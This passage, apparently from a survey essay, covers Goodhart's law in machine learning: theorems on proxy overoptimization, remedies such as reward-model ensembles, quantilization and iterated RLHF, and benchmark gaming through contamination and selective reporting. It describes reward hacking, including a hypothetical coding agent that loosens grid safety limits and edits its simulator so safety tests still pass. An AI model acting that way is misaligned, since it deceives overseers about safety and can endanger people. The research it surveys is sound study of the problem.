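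Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out two cases without assuming independence and revised the terms. In the benign form, the correlation between proxy and goal fades as selection gets stricter, but the goal still rises towards its maximum. In the weak form, the average goal stays below some level short of the maximum, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" for their power-law result, in which the goal returns to its ordinary average, but that result would count only as weak under the new definitions.

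In the first case, goal and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high threshold m, the average goal of the candidates that pass is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With c = 0, this is the familiar result for independent noise. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which makes a + c positive, so the effect is always benign. The quantity a + c is also the covariance between the goal and the proxy. In the normal case, the goal can therefore fall only if it was negatively correlated with the proxy from the start, which measuring the correlation would have revealed. This does not apply to Kwa and colleagues' example because its errors are normal only within separate groups of candidates.

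In the other case, the goal follows an exponential distribution, the error follows a power law, and large errors happen mostly to candidates with a low goal. The average goal then falls towards zero, its minimum, in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b is now the power of the error's tail. A larger b means a lighter tail, so the goal falls faster when extreme errors are rarer, the opposite of what the earlier results would suggest. This happens because the example links the two quantities so that, with a lighter tail, a candidate's goal has to be closer to zero before its error can be huge. This is one constructed example and not a general law, but it means that a developer who knows only the tail of the error cannot tell how bad the outcome will be.

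### Limits on capability

The theorems so far mostly concern what happens to a given proxy. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) asked how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make its proxy safe. They consider objectives that reward outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. Their baseline is an agent that knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes, such as a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. A highly competent agent with a slightly wrong objective can do much worse than this baseline.

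In one hypothetical example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent is competent enough to loosen the limits to reduce shutdowns and to edit the simulator so that the tests still pass.

They proved a lower bound on the information a safe proxy must contain. In the simplest version, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the bound is

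(1 / p) × D

where p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, and D is the KL divergence between the safety the designer requires and the safety of an arbitrary outcome. If the designer wants a safe outcome half the time and 1 percent of outcomes are safe, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. That is about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs, so the theorem is alarming only if safe outcomes are far rarer than this or if p is far smaller. Marklund and colleagues argue that both are true in complex environments, and suggest that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of terabytes.

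The bound also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Reward models work because this assumption is false. A model that has learned that people dislike one insulting answer will give other insulting answers lower scores too. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a version in which all outcomes within a group have the same value, but the value of one group still gives no information about the value of another.

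Their other main result is more encouraging, and they call it Goldilocks' Law. The agent now chooses a distribution over policies, P, to maximize

λ × (average proxy reward) − KL(P, P₀)

where P₀ is an even mixture of the best harmless policies and λ is the strength of optimization, the inverse of the β in a KL penalty. However little information a proxy is allowed to contain, there is some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero for which the agent does better than the harmless baseline. The only condition is that some of the harmless policies are in fact better than others. Together with the lower bound, this gives the shape that experimenters had measured: a little optimization helps, and unlimited optimization of the same simple proxy ends in disaster.

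Goldilocks' Law requires only weak assumptions, but its conclusion is also weak. It guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but the designer's own proxy may not be one. It also doesn't give the right value of λ or the size of the improvement, which could be tiny. A developer still has to find the peak by experiment.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point for general-purpose AI in advance, so developers should accept a limit on optimization as a matter of principle. They think the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default, because the gap between proxy and goal is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a milder outcome. This goes further than the theorems do, because the harmful outcomes also require narrow conditions, such as an error with a heavier tail than the goal. The two reward models that Kwa and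 colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed.

Maier and colleagues' claim about the breaking point is better supported. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule requires a limit on the angle, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang's requires knowing the tail of the error, which depends on events too rare to appear in most samples. In the worked example, a developer who carefully checked 500 random candidates would have a 61 percent chance of finding no errors. If that happened, the proxy would seem perfect, and the developer would have no reason to stop at 100 draws rather than continue to 2,500.

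## 2016–2026: Remedies from social science and their counterparts in machine learning

A developer who cannot predict how much optimization a proxy can withstand can still try to make it withstand more. Social scientists had suggested several remedies for measures applied to people, including using more than one indicator, weakening the rewards, renewing the measure, and working out beforehand how people will respond. Each has a counterpart in machine learning, where researchers can test it far more cheaply than a government can test a change to its schools.

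### Several reward models at once

Campbell hoped that several imperfect indicators would be safer than one, but Ridgway doubted it. The nearest counterpart in machine learning is an ensemble, a group of reward models that all score the same answer. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. They tried three ways of combining the scores into one reward: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

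Suppose the five models give a sound answer scores between 0.9 and 1.1, with a mean of 1. A nonsensical answer exploits a flaw in one model, which scores it 6, while the other four score it 0. The mean for the nonsensical answer is 1.2, so training a policy on the mean would favor it. Its lowest score is 0, and its mean minus half the variance is −1.7, so the sound answer ranks higher under either of those rules. Using the lowest score prevents a very high score on one indicator from making up for failure on all the others, as it can with the mean.

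Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In some experiments they also flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers. With best-of-n sampling up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles raised the final true reward by about 30 percent over the average single model, and by about 75 percent when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimization, but the two more cautious rules did not. Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the cautious rules reduced the decline in true reward but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered its performance considerably.

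The team also tracked how much the five models disagreed. When a policy trained on the mean of their scores, the variance among those scores almost tripled, even with clean labels. The policy had apparently moved towards answers that some of the models overrated, like the nonsense in the example.

All five models, however, had started from the same pretrained network, and their labels came from another network. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons and varied the pretraining too. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task. On held-out comparisons, models of the same size were almost equally accurate. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they ranked different ones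 first more than half the time. Models from the same run agreed more, partly because they shared mistakes.

For Reddit summaries, a larger reward model judged the results of best-of-n sampling. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's in 85.3 percent of comparisons. An ensemble of five reward models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3 percent, and an ensemble of five from different runs raised it to 90 percent. The improvement from using different runs is real but modest, given that it requires pretraining five networks.

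Eisenstein and colleagues found forms of reward hacking that the ensembles did not prevent. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8 percent to about half. Lists were equally common among the answers that labelers had preferred and those they had rejected, so the preference data did not favour them. Summaries doubled in length when models were trained for quality, but became short and left out numbers when models were trained for factual accuracy. All the reward models in each ensemble scored these changes as improvements, so no rule for combining their scores could correct the error.

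Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues proved a corresponding limit in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026). As developers average more reward models, the policy approaches the one they would get by averaging every model their training procedure could produce. That average removes errors that vary randomly between models but leaves shared errors in full. If shared errors account for 30 percent of the variance of one model's error, averaging n models leaves 0.3 + 0.7/n of that variance, which is 44 percent with five models and 31 percent with a hundred. Coste and colleagues likewise found little difference between four models and five. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimization* (2024) reports that one reward model with three output layers reached about the same true reward as three separate models, perhaps because the separate models were not very independent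 either.

Ridgway's doubt was therefore largely justified for near-copies of one indicator. Campbell had more varied indicators in mind, so ensembles are a weak test of his idea. Training for quality made summaries too long and training for accuracy made them too short, so a reward that combined the two might keep length moderate, much as targets for both weight and number would restrain a nail factory. Eisenstein and colleagues did not test this, because each of their ensembles contained models for a single task.

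### Weaker optimization

In economists' models of incentive pay, the bonus should be weak when the measure it rewards is badly distorted. The simplest counterpart in machine learning is to stop training early, and Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty has much the same effect. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived an exact expression for the harm a proxy's errors do under such a penalty. An error multiplies an answer's relative odds by some factor, and halving the penalty squares that factor, so a stronger penalty helps most where the errors are largest.

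In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed another kind of restraint, quantilization. A quantilizer ranks the answers that the starting policy might give by their proxy score. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, rather than taking the best, and keeps the relative odds of the answers within that fraction. If q is 1 percent, no answer can become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the starting policy. The quantilizer therefore does at most 1/q times as much harm, on average, as the starting policy. This guarantee covers any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of, and it doesn't depend on the shape of the proxy's errors.

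A KL penalty offers no such protection. In the example of catastrophic Goodhart, a policy raised the chance of an overrated answer from one in a billion to one in 100 with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. A quantilizer with q = 1 percent could raise it to one in 10 million at most.

The price is easiest to see in the earlier example in which the goal has a standard normal distribution and the proxy overrates 1 candidate in 1,000 by 10 points:

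| Fraction kept (q) | Picks with the error | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.4 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | almost all | almost 0 |

The guarantee allows the share of bad picks to rise from 0.1 percent to 0.1 percent divided by q, and in this example it reaches that limit. At q = 0.1 percent, the guarantee allows every pick to be bad. A developer therefore needs a rough idea of how often the starting policy does harm before choosing q. A cautious q also limits improvement when the proxy is accurate. Even if the proxy has no errors, keeping the top 1 percent gives an average goal value of 2.7, however much better the best candidates are. The guarantee limits harm but doesn't ensure that the policy improves.

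A weak bonus works in the economists' models because employees do some unmeasured work for its own sake. A quantilizer also relies on behaviour that existed before the reward was introduced. It therefore suits a language model that has learned to imitate people, but works poorly for an untrained network, whose existing behaviour is of little use.

### Fresh comparisons

The Texas state test used very similar questions from year to year, which made it easier to coach pupils. An obvious remedy is to keep writing new questions. Developers do something similar when they collect comparisons of the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model on them and then continue training the policy.

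Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict how much this should help. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, a single round of training gives a true reward of d(α − β ln d), where β is the constant that bends the curve. Split the same distance into k rounds of length d/k, each with a new reward model. Every round then gains

(d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k))

and the k rounds together give

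d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The benefit of retraining is therefore βd ln k. If α = 1 and β = 0.4, the true reward from a single round peaks at 1.79, when d = 4.48. Covering the same distance in two rounds adds 0.4 × 4.48 × ln 2 = 1.24, for a total of 3.03. A third round would add another 0.73 and a fourth 0.52.

The derivation assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances d can be summed across rounds. The formula can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because the predicted reward grows without limit as k rises. It is also unreliable for very small changes to the policy, and it greatly overstates the gain from very short rounds. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail below some minimum distance and left others to find that minimum.

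Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In each round, the gold model evaluated answers to 1,000 instructions, and the team trained a new reward model, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. In the first round, the true reward collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and fell below its starting value. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement from retraining came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

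Training each reward model on the comparisons from all the rounds so far gave the best results, partly because it used more data. But using only the latest comparisons, which kept the amount of data constant, also did much better than a single round, so fresh comparisons helped too.

Results also depended on the policy from which each round started. Resetting the policy to its original state before every round was the most reliable approach. Continuing from the previous round's policy, as Gao and colleagues' sum of distances implies, was the worst. The continued policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Its answers had also become less varied, which left later training with less variety to select from.

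These results don't refute the formula, because each round ran far past its peak instead of covering a short, planned distance. A logarithm would also produce roughly this pattern of fading gains. But the results do suggest that the formula's assumptions are fragile in practice, since a new reward model did not undo the damage of earlier rounds. The reset that worked best has no equivalent in human institutions. When the Bank of England brought back the corset in 1976, the banks still knew how they had avoided it the first time.

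New comparisons cost money, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reweighted the old ones and retrained the reward model on them. A comparison counts four times as much if the current policy is twice as likely as the original to write each of its two answers, and a quarter as much if it is half as likely. The reward model then concentrates on the kinds of answers that the policy now produces. The team reports better results than standard training on summaries and chatbot answers. But reweighting adds no human opinions about answers unlike those labelers have already seen, and once the policy has changed a lot, a handful of old comparisons carry nearly all the weight. Ackermann and colleagues flatten the weights to limit this problem, which introduces some bias.

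Retraining can even make things worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the policy's answers determine which data the reward model learns from next. A policy that concentrates on overrated answers can fill the new data with them, and retraining then reinforces the error. In their small experiments, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. Their remedy adds a term to the policy's objective that accounts for how each answer will change the reward model at the next retraining. They report that it prevented this in simulations and with a language model of 1 billion parameters. The theory assumes that a reward model's training has a single best solution, which is not generally true of neural networks. Making a policy account for its influence on the reward model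 is also risky, because the exact form of the term gives a bonus to answers that push the reward model towards overrating them.

### Predicting the response

Gauthier and colleagues' remedy depends on predicting how one side will react to the other, as Lucas had recommended to economists. Machine-learning researchers had already applied this approach to rules that sort people.

Suppose a bank wants to lend to anyone with a credit score of at least 600. A loan is valuable enough that applicants will pay to raise their score by up to 50 points, without becoming any more likely to repay. If the bank announces a threshold of 600, everyone with a true score of at least 550 will pass. Moritz Hardt and colleagues called this problem strategic classification in a 2016 paper. If the bank announces a threshold of 650, only applicants with a true score of at least 600 can reach it. The bank then lends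 to the right people, but an honest applicant with a true score of 620 has to pay for 30 extra points to get a loan.

Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, extended this reasoning to formulas that predict a number. The second author is the Charles Goodhart after whom the law is named. In their model, a statistician fits a formula to honest historical data and publishes it. The formula multiplies each feature of a person, such as income, by a coefficient b. People want a high prediction, so they report x + a instead of the true value x. In the simplest case, the distortion costs them ca²/2 for each feature. One more unit of a raises the prediction by b and costs ca, so people stop at

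a = b/c

This is almost the same as the worker's choice in Baker's model, with the coefficient in place of the bonus. For each feature, the prediction is too high by b × a = b²/c, and each person spends b²/(2c) on the distortion. With coefficients of 2 and 1 and c = 4, every prediction is too high by (4 + 1)/4 = 1.25, and every person spends 0.625.

The squared coefficients connect the model with ridge regression, a standard method that reduces overfitting by limiting their sum. Hennessy and Goodhart showed that the error from manipulation is exactly that limit divided by c, so a tighter limit also reduces this error in proportion. Lasso regression instead limits the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. It suits a case where distorting a feature by less than one unit costs almost nothing and distorting it by more is prohibitively expensive. Everyone then distorts each feature that has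 a nonzero coefficient by one unit, and the prediction rises by the sum that lasso limits.

Ridge and lasso are imperfect remedies because a tight limit on the coefficients also makes predictions worse for honest people. Hennessy and Goodhart therefore proposed a procedure that removes the error entirely in their model. The statistician calculates how the people in the historical data would have distorted their features under each candidate set of coefficients, then chooses the set that predicts best from the features distorted in response to it.

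The correction depends on how the cost of distorting a feature grows. If the cost depends on the absolute size of the distortion, as in the example, the coefficients stay the same and the formula subtracts 1.25 for everyone. If it depends on the percentage distortion, the coefficients have to shrink. When c = 4, a coefficient of 2 becomes 1.46. People then inflate the feature by 37 percent, which brings the total effect back to 2 (1.46 × 1.37).

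The predictions are now correct, but people still distort their features, and nobody gains from it. Anyone who stopped would receive an unfairly low prediction. Hennessy and Goodhart showed that a statistician who ignores this waste will choose looser limits on the coefficients than society would want. Averaging different formulas reduces the waste. If one formula uses only the first feature and another uses only the second, with equal coefficients, averaging them cuts what people spend on distortion by half. Averaging helps more when the formulas differ more, as with ensembles of reward models, but here the reason is that each coefficient becomes smaller and less worth exploiting.

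The procedure requires the statistician to know the cost of distortion, and the exact corrections assume that this cost is the same for everyone. Hennessy and Goodhart cite work by Frankel and Kartik in which differences between people make it impossible to remove the error completely.

The developer of a language model sets the KL penalty and therefore knows its size. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used this to calculate how a model would respond to a reward without training anything. The developer samples answers from the starting model, scores them with the proxy and with a trusted judge, and weights each answer by e^(r/β), where r is its proxy score and β is the size of the penalty. The weighted average of the judge's scores shows how well an ideal policy trained on that proxy would do, so the developer can compare several reward models and keep the best. This is similar to Hennessy and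 Goodhart's procedure, since both apply the expected response to old data.

In tests on summaries and safety, these estimates usually settled after fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt, but took longer when penalties were weak. The tests used the same reward model as the proxy and to judge the results, so they did not check whether the method can predict overoptimization. Best-of-n sampling came close to the ideal reward calculated for each distance from the starting model, but proximal policy optimization and two other training methods gained clearly less. The calculation is therefore not enough to predict exactly what a training algorithm will do.

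### A whole set of possible goals

A developer who knows only that a proxy is correlated with the goal could prepare for every goal that fits this description. Laidlaw and colleagues, who defined reward hacking in terms of a proxy's correlation with the true reward under a base policy, proposed training on the proxy minus a penalty:

σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²

Here r is the correlation, σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy, and χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. χ² is calculated from the ratio of how often the new policy chooses each action in each situation to how often the base policy does. It equals the average of the squared ratios over the base policy's behaviour, minus 1.

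The squares heavily penalize making rare actions more frequent. If a policy raises the frequency of an action from one in a billion to one in 100, χ² is about 100,000 and its square root about 316. With r = 0.9 and σ = 1, the penalty is about 138. In the example of catastrophic Goodhart, the same change raised the proxy by roughly 10, so the penalty would outweigh the gain.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, went further and trained the policy against the worst goal in the set. Scale the proxy and the true reward so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. Any true reward with correlation r is then r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times something uncorrelated with it. Nobody knows what that something is, so the method assumes that it penalizes the policy's other changes as much as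 it can. If the policy raises the proxy by p, its true reward rises by at least

r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²)

The last square root measures all the changes in behaviour that did not help raise the proxy. Suppose a policy has p = 1 and χ² = 2, which makes this root 1. With r = 0.9, the true reward rises by at least 0.9 − 0.44 = 0.46 standard deviations. With r = 0.6, the bound is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the policy might be worse than the one it replaced. A policy does well under this rule by raising the proxy with as few other changes as possible.

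Liu and colleagues compared their method with the simpler penalty in five simulated environments. They report higher rewards in the worst case, as expected since they trained for it, but also higher average rewards and less variation across a wide range of correlations. A version for goals that are weighted sums of known features shows which features the worst goal would weight most heavily, so a designer can see where the proxy is vulnerable.

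Taking the lowest score in an ensemble applies the same idea to five possible goals instead of infinitely many. None of the remedies that Campbell or the economists proposed closely resembles this idea, probably because a manager could hardly apply it to people. The manager would need a record of how often employees did each thing before the bonus was introduced and how far they have departed from that pattern since. A developer can estimate both by running the two policies, and Liu and colleagues found that the quality of these estimates was crucial.

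The correlation is harder to obtain, because calculating it requires measuring the true goal. A developer whose sample contained none of the rare overrated candidates would conclude that r = 1. The penalty would then be zero, and the method would optimize the proxy without restraint.

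## 2019–2026: Benchmarks as targets for AI developers

Customers, investors and other researchers judge AI developers by their published scores on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed way of grading the answers. Officials judged the schools and police departments Campbell wrote about in a similar way. Developers who want high scores also decide how to train their models, how often to test them and which results to publish.

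Traditionally, developers may use one part of the data, the training set, however they like, and they compare their models on the rest, the test set. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, acknowledges that critics have long cited Goodhart's law against this practice. Thousands of researchers use the same test set for years, and each time they adjust a model after seeing its score, they may fit it a little more closely to those particular examples.

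In theory, reusing a test set to choose models can make its scores much less accurate. If researchers choose k models without looking at a test set of n examples, the scores should be wrong by at most about √(ln k / n). If they use earlier scores to choose later models, the error can reach about √(k/n), according to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019). For 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, these rough limits are 3 and 32 percentage points, and an error of 32 points would make almost any ranking worthless.

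### New photographs for old tests

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked how much damage had occurred. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost ten years. The team built a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid workers to pick out the ones showing a given object.

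Every model did worse on the new photographs. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the results lay close to the line

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

so models that had scored 90 and 95 percent would now score about 79 and 88. A lead of five points had grown to more than eight. On ImageNet the slope was 1.11.

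The better and generally newer models lost less accuracy on the new photographs. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most years of tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably slightly harder, and supported this by building other ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidates. Average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test when they used the photographs that the most workers had picked, and 12 points lower when they matched the original test's pick rates. The labels were correct in both cases, so small differences in how people choose photographs can account for a drop of this size.

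Recht and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this argument. If overfitting had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, the ranking would have stayed the same and the newer models would still have scored higher.

### Kaggle's hidden scores

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, offers a cleaner test for overfitting. It splits each test set into a public and a private part, usually at random. Entrants see only their public score during the competition, and the private score decides who wins. With a random split, the two parts should be about equally hard, so a large gap between the scores would suggest overfitting to the public part.

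*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private test scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. It found little overfitting, even in a competition with 35,000 submissions. Among the best entries, the gap between the two scores was usually under one percentage point. Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had larger average gaps, but these had either very little test data (one had only 90 public test examples) or a split that was not properly random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

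The Kaggle results are weaker evidence against Campbell's law than they seem, because entrants gained nothing from a high public score unless they also scored well on the private test data. Campbell recommended this kind of independent check. Most ImageNet users faced no such check, so it is more surprising that the benchmark remained a useful measure of progress, although its stakes were mostly academic.

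### Why reuse did so little damage

Part of the explanation is that researchers kept testing similar models, which gives far fewer chances of a lucky score than testing the same number of unrelated ones. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the images, compared with the 62 percent expected if their mistakes were independent.

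ImageNet's size helped too. Mania and colleagues calculated that researchers could test about 257,000 models of average accuracy on its 50,000 test images and still have a 95 percent chance that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. The calculation assumes that nobody used earlier scores to choose later models. Researchers do use them, but Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt had argued that they mostly check only whether a new model beats the previous best, which limits how much they learn about the test set.

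Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, deliberately broke the rule against using the test set to choose training settings. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks, trying 30 combinations of settings at a time, and picked the best combination using either the test set or separate data. Picking on the test set inflated the scores on every benchmark, but often by less than other sources of noise, such as which examples happened to be in the test set. The ranking of models barely changed as long as every model was treated the same way. Comparisons were unfair only when one model was tuned on the test set and the other was not.

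### Questions that leak into the training data

Language-model developers train their models on huge collections of text that they choose themselves and rarely publish. These collections may contain a benchmark's questions and answers. A leaked answer raises a model's score without improving the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) measured this with a new version of GSM8k, a popular set of arithmetic word problems. The new version, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from a language model. The team checked that these were no harder than the old ones. People solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones. When shown four old problems and a new one, they picked out the new one 22 percent of the time, close to the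 20 percent expected by chance. Two language models from before GSM8k's release did about equally well on both sets.

Some newer models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems in GSM1k. Phi and Mistral models of almost every size scored lower, while the strongest models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. This pattern is more worrying than the one Recht and colleagues found, because scores that are inflated unequally can change how models rank. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on GSM1k, and Zhang and colleagues called this evidence of Goodhart's law.

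Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k's text tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that they had partly memorized it. But the relationship was loose. One of the models with the most inflated scores showed little sign of having memorized the questions, and another model family had a few of them in its training data but no inflation. Developers can also raise a score by collecting similar problems for training, or by keeping whichever version of a model does best on the benchmark.

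Training a model on problems similar to those in a benchmark is close to teaching to the test in schools, and it can happen without any leak of the test questions. As a result, benchmarks that are meant to measure similar skills rank models differently. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, propose giving every model the same preparation for a test before comparing scores. This makes the comparison fairer, but the scores then measure how well a model does after extra training, whereas customers use the model as released.

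Campbell's law covers developers who deliberately train models on test questions, much as the contractors in Texarkana taught test questions to students. It fits accidental leaks less well, because a program that gathers text from the web can pick up a famous benchmark without anyone wanting a better score. GSM1k results cannot be used to tell such leaks from cheating. There was also little sign of the second kind of damage Campbell described, which is damage to the activity itself. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model with 25 times as many parameters.

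### Choosing which score to publish

Chatbot Arena, launched in 2023, publicly ranks models by visitors' votes, so it has no answer key that could leak. A visitor types any question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 percent of their contests.

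*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined two million of these contests and found that some companies privately tested many unreleased models. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. The Arena published a score only for the model that a company released, so the company could release whichever variant had scored highest, which is best-of-n selection among whole models.

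Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model to see how much luck could contribute. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also simulated testing more variants, but their figures are hard to reconcile. They report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 for 20 in another, although more variants should produce a larger gain.

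LMArena, the company that runs the ranking, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error, and that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between variants. It estimated that testing 50 variants raises a score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage fades as new votes come in. It also said that its policy, published in March 2024, let any developer test as many variants as the system had room for.

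A rough calculation suggests that LMArena is right about how much luck can raise a score but wrong that the amount is negligible. The copies' margins of about 20 points either way imply a standard error of about 10. The best of 27 identical models would then score about 20 points too high when the company chose it. A gain of 100 points from choosing among 10 variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65, so most of that gain would have to come from real differences between the variants.

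New votes remove the part of a variant's score that came from luck, but the developer still benefits from having picked the variant that Arena voters like best. LMArena considers this a good thing because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Picking by votes does that only if voters like what other users need. The programmer Simon Willison criticized an earlier reply from the Arena for ignoring a company's incentive to enter dozens of models and hide the weaker scores, which outsiders could have used to judge how well the company was doing overall.

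Developers can also train on the questions that Arena visitors ask. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate against a rival on 500 Arena questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, slipped from 66.5 to 65.9 percent. LMArena objected that a language model, not Arena voters, had judged the answers. The experiment therefore shows that training on Arena data can greatly raise a model's win rate on similar questions, but not how much it would improve the model's Arena ranking.

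Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Several of the study's authors worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticized, and LMArena's business depends on trust in its ranking. LMArena said it would mark retired models and state explicitly in its policy that every developer may test several variants. Under its plan, if a company tests more than ten variants at once, the released model's score will be provisional until that model receives 2,000 new votes.

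Selective reporting can be more blatant. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The team used different models for different benchmarks, so customers could not get all the advertised results from a single model.

Selective reporting fits Campbell's law better than the other failures in this period do. Companies with a lot to gain from a higher benchmark score found ways to raise it without building a better model. Goodhart's law also covers this, but less specifically. Neither law includes the regressional effect, in which picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the winning score even when the selection is honest.

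### A test that rejects correct answers

A benchmark can also fail because its grading was wrong from the start. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real program's code and a description of a bug, and hidden tests check the model's fix. Its 500 tasks come from 12 public software projects. OpenAI introduced this version in 2024, after three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to remove unfair ones.

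In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that one of its older models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the tasks. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned. One required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. Another task described one fault, but its tests covered three.

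The 59.4 percent applies only to the audited tasks and amounts to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark. When models solved a third of the tasks, most of their failures probably reflected a lack of skill. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9 percent, which leaves about 95 failures. If the best model failed all 82 flawed tasks, only about 13 of its failures would be evidence about its ability.

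Neither law predicted this failure, although it resembles Goodhart's law in that the benchmark became less informative as developers pursued higher scores. The benchmark's flaws were there from the start, and they mattered whether or not developers gamed it. It would have become less informative even if models had improved for unrelated reasons.

OpenAI also found leaked answers. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required an unmentioned parameter called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Each reproduced the original repair or details of the task description for some tasks. The questioning model sometimes gave hints,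 and OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks had leaked.

Leaks and bad tests make each other worse. A capable model can solve a fair task without having seen the answer, but to solve an unfair one it may need to have memorized the name that the hidden test expects. Once the best models could solve nearly all the fair tasks, the remaining differences between their scores depended increasingly on memorization.

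### The replacements in late 2026

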